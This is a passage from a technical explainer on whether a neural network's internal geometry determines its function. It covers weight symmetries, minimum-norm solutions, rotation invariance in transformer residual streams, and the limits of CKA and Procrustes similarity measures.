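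Inserting $Q$ raises the cosine between the two hidden states from 0 to 0.95 and the distance between them from 1.41 to 2.24. Changing the function without changing the geometry is even easier. Swapping the two rows of $W_2$ swaps the network's two outputs but leaves the hidden states unchanged.

### Which solutions fix the geometry

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derive all the weights that minimise a two-layer linear network's mean squared error on a set of training inputs $X$. They assume that the hidden layer is wide enough not to restrict the map from input to output, so every local minimum of the error is a global one. They divide the optimal solutions into four families, according to what else the weights minimise.

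| Family | Also minimises | Dot products between hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$, the size of the whole map | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | determined by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | determined by the training data |

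Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network places 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories. To show how much freedom the first two families allow, they found optimal weights for which the table of hidden values forms a picture of an elephant.

In the two minimum-norm families, the hidden states can differ only by a shared rotation or reflection. For example, the squared weights sum to 4 in the original network but 22 in the network with $Q$. Multiplying a hidden coordinate by $q$ requires dividing its outgoing weights by $q$ to keep the function the same, and $q^2+1/q^2$ is smallest when $q=1$. Only rotations and reflections leave the sum at 4.

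However, knowing the geometry still doesn't tell us the function, even in these families. Let $USV^\top$ be the singular value decomposition of the least-squares map from inputs to outputs. In the minimum weight-norm family, the table of dot products between hidden states is

$$X^\top VSV^\top X$$

The hidden geometry does not depend on the matrix $U$, which sets the directions of the outputs, so two tasks whose outputs differ by a rotation or reflection, such as the swapped outputs above, have the same hidden geometry. Networks in one of these families must have the same geometry if they solve the same task, but they can also have the same geometry when they solve different tasks.

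Braun and colleagues also simulated comparisons between such networks. They changed the weights in small random steps while keeping each network optimal, and repeatedly correlated two networks' tables of distances between hidden states. For least-squares networks, the correlation fluctuated unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. For minimum-norm networks, it stayed constant but was below 1 when the two networks came from different minimum-norm families.

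They then used linear regression to predict one network's hidden states from another's. The quality of the prediction depended more on which families the networks came from than on whether they computed the same function. This is less surprising given that the task had only four training examples. If a network's four hidden states are linearly independent, as they usually are in the least-squares family, a linear map can match any four targets exactly.

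### Noise in the weights

Networks with these different geometries have the same test error, because test error depends only on the function a network computes. Braun and colleagues proved that noise in the inputs also adds the same expected error to each network. This added error is proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$, in which $Q$ cancels.

Noise in the weights does create one. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected error on the training data is

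$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of training examples and $c$ doesn't depend on which optimal weights we choose. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this error, so robustness to noise in the weights forces networks with the same task to have the same hidden geometry. For the two inputs in the example, the part that depends on the weights is 5.5 times as large with $Q$ as without it (22 compared with 4).

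This suggests that the geometry of trained networks varies less than we might expect from the elephant example. Weight decay penalises $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, so in a linear network it favours one of the families with fixed geometry. But training doesn't always remove the variation. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that recurrent networks trained on the same task can perform similarly and still have very different internal solutions.

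Braun and colleagues also tested a non-linear network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They changed its hidden values for 1,024 training images until the table of these values resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any of the images. This doesn't guarantee that the function stayed the same, since the output scores and the predictions for new images could still change.

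They also made changes that preserve the function exactly, such as adding hidden units with outgoing weights of zero, or duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights. They could also multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, because the network used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. As the linear theory suggests, all these changes made the network less robust to noise in the weights. Duplicating units reduced robustness less than the other changes did, because the noise partly averaged out. None of the changes made the network more sensitive to noise in the inputs.

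### What a transformer's residual stream allows

The layers of one transformer have much less freedom. If we rotate the states after layer 9 but not the update from layer 10, the addition mixes two coordinate systems. We can, however, rotate the whole stream. Take a Pre-LN model with RMSNorm, and absorb its gains into the matrices that read from the stream. Rotation doesn't change a state's length, so for any orthogonal $Q$

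$$\mathrm{Norm}(Qh)=Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)$$

If we multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$, and replace every reading matrix $W$ with $WQ^\top$, each sublayer computes

$$WQ^\top Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)=W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)$$

as before. *SliceGPT* (2024) proved this invariance and used it to compress language models.

A shared rotation doesn't change cosine similarity, Euclidean shift or CKA, so this freedom doesn't affect comparisons between layers of one model. According to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), we can also multiply the whole stream by one positive number without changing the network's function. This multiplies every Euclidean shift by the same factor, so ratios of shifts within a model are meaningful, but raw shifts can't be compared directly between models.

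We can't insert an arbitrary invertible matrix $Q$ before RMSNorm and undo it with $Q^{-1}$ afterwards, because $Q$ can change the lengths of different states by different factors, which RMSNorm then removes. Suppose $Q$ multiplies the first coordinate by 10. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (10, 0) and (0, 1), and RMSNorm makes them equally long. Applying $Q^{-1}$ then leaves the first state a tenth as long as it should be, so the next matrix receives the wrong input.

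An attention head allows more freedom. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that we can apply any invertible matrix to a head's values without changing the head's output, if its output matrix reverses the change. Angles between value vectors are therefore as arbitrary as those between hidden states in the two-layer linear network.

If each layer has its own rotation, the residual path needs an extra matrix to convert between coordinate systems. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes this requirement for SliceGPT. In a model compressed with SliceGPT, the cosine between neighbouring states partly measures the change of coordinates, so we would have to undo the rotations before interpreting it. The rotations would not affect CKA.

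LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each state's coordinates, so in a Pre-LN model that uses it, we could also add 10 to every coordinate of every embedding without changing any prediction. This would raise the cosine between the states (1, −1) and (−1, 1) from −1 to 0.98. Raw cosines in such a model are therefore partly arbitrary unless we first subtract that mean from each state.

### Directions that no layer reads

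A coordinate that no later matrix reads still affects normalisation. Suppose the layers read only the first two coordinates, and two tokens have the states (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0). Setting the third coordinate to 12 in both states raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.85. Both lengths grow from 5 to 13, so RMSNorm now makes the first two coordinates 2.6 times smaller than it did with the third at 0. Making the matrices that read them 2.6 times as large would compensate exactly, and the network would produce the same output with a very different geometry.

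This works only because both states have the same length. If a third token has the state (6, 8, 0), the same change lengthens it from 10 to 15.6, a factor of only 1.56. The larger reading matrices would then make the later layers' input from this token about 1.7 times too large. The unread coordinate therefore changes what later layers receive unless its size is proportional to the length of each state.

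Reordering layers can also change the geometry without changing the function. Suppose the state starts at (10, 0, 0), one layer always adds (0, 10, 0), and the next always adds (0, 0, 1). The cosine between input and output is 0.71 for the first layer and 0.998 for the second. If we swap the layers, the cosine becomes 0.995 for the new first layer and 0.71 for the new second layer, while the final state and every prediction stay the same. The cosines correctly measure how far each layer turns the state, but the network's overall function doesn't determine them.

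### Important features with little variance

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports experiments suggesting that misleading geometry is not rare in trained networks. The researchers trained small networks to compute two independent properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was the parity of four others, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The trained networks computed both properties perfectly on new inputs.

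Both properties mattered equally to the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of this experiment, reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, while the hard one, parity, explained only about 5%. When only the two directions with the most variance were kept, the network still computed the easy property perfectly, but its answers for parity were no better than chance.

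A cosine can therefore badly underestimate a loss of information. A layer that erased all the information about parity would remove 5% of a centred state's squared length, so the cosine between its input and output would be $\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 0.97. That is above Shao and colleagues' threshold of 0.95, so the layer would count as idle. Erasing the easy property would lower the cosine to about 0.71.

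Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used both directions. For each property, they calculated the difference between the average hidden states with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of this vector. This could reverse the network's answers about one property without affecting the other. The hard property's direction had less variance, but a shorter shift along it was enough to reverse the answers.

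The gap in variance between the easy and hard properties was traced to two main causes. Networks usually learn easy properties before hard ones such as parity, and parity can be computed in several ways, each of which produces different hidden states. Training on parity first narrowed the gap. Training on parity first and also counting the variance from all patterns of its inputs eliminated it.

Similarity scores can rank networks by the wrong property. Two networks that both computed parities could score as less similar to each other than either was to a network that only copied individual inputs. This happened with both Euclidean and cosine distances.

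Transformers had related biases, but the property that explained the most variance depended on the part of the model. In one experiment, encoder-decoder transformers read strings of nested brackets and answered several questions about them. The maximum nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, while a simpler property, the type of the first bracket, explained the most near the decoder's output. A boundary in a layer similarity matrix could therefore mark a change in which property explains the most variance, even if the model uses the same properties on both sides.

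We can't correct for this by assuming complex properties always have little variance. One type of image classifier with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with a particular optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard property. These experiments used tasks with known properties, so they don't show how large the imbalance is in a language model.

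### Similarity and what a readout can recover

CKA can also change drastically when the function stays the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes how Davari and colleagues took two identical sets of hidden states and moved one input's state in one copy. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. For example, if 10,000 states are spread evenly over 50 directions, moving one of them far enough lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.0007. CKA falls because the moved state dominates the table of dot products for its own copy but hardly affects the table for the other copy.

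Davari and colleagues also altered several layers of a network to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, almost without changing the network's function. A network's function therefore can't be inferred from a CKA matrix alone, though this doesn't mean that ordinary training produces arbitrary scores.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, make the best case for a link between geometry and function. They ask how similarly linear readouts from two sets of hidden states behave. Let $z$ be a target with one value for each input. From the first set of centred states, $X$, we fit the weights $w$ that make $Xw$ match the target as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights. We fit $v$ to the second set, $Y$, in the same way. If the targets are random, with equal variance and no correlation between inputs, then

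$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Xw)\cdot(Yv)\right]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert Xw\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert Yv\rVert^2}}$$

Linear CKA therefore measures how well the two readouts agree, on average over all these targets. This interpretation doesn't depend on geometric intuition, but the average gives most weight to features with high variance. Because of the penalty, a feature's contribution to each readout is proportional to its variance, so its contribution to the average is proportional to the square of its variance. If one feature has 50% of the variance in a single direction and another has 5%, the first contributes 100 times as much to the average. Erasing the weaker feature would leave CKA at about 0.995 if the remaining variance were spread thinly over many directions.

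CCA corresponds to a penalty on the size of the readout's output instead of its weights, so strong and weak features count equally. Applying the matrix $Q$ from the opening example does not change CCA, because a readout can still recover the same targets using different weights. It can change linear CKA, which depends on the size of those weights. A low CKA score may therefore mean that information is still present but requires larger weights to read.

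Harvey and colleagues also give a guarantee for the Procrustes distance, which is the smallest Euclidean distance between two sets of states after rotating or reflecting one of them. They scale both sets to have the same total variance, so that this distance $p$ lies between 0 and 1.41. Let $D$ be the root-mean-square distance between the two readouts' outputs over random targets. They prove that

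$$\frac{p^4}{R}\le D^2\le\frac{4p^2-p^4}{R}$$

where $R$ is the participation ratio (the effective number of dimensions) of the difference between the two tables of dot products.

A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts agree closely on average. For example, if $p=0.1$ and $R=2$, $D$ is at most 0.14, when it could otherwise be as high as 1.41. Close agreement between readouts constrains the Procrustes distance much less when there are many dimensions. If $D=0.1$, the Procrustes distance is at most 0.38 when $R=2$, but it can reach 1 when $R=100$.

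This guarantee is compatible with the counterexamples because it concerns an average over random targets, while a network's function depends on particular targets. In Davari and colleagues' example, the moved state dominates the average, but a readout can still recover the class labels. Harvey and colleagues suggest using fixed targets suited to the networks being compared. For a transformer, these could be properties of the text that later layers are known to depend on.

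Even then, a good readout would not show that the network uses the information. When Braun and colleagues added hidden units with outgoing weights of zero, a new readout could recover whatever those units contained, but the original network's output did not depend on them.
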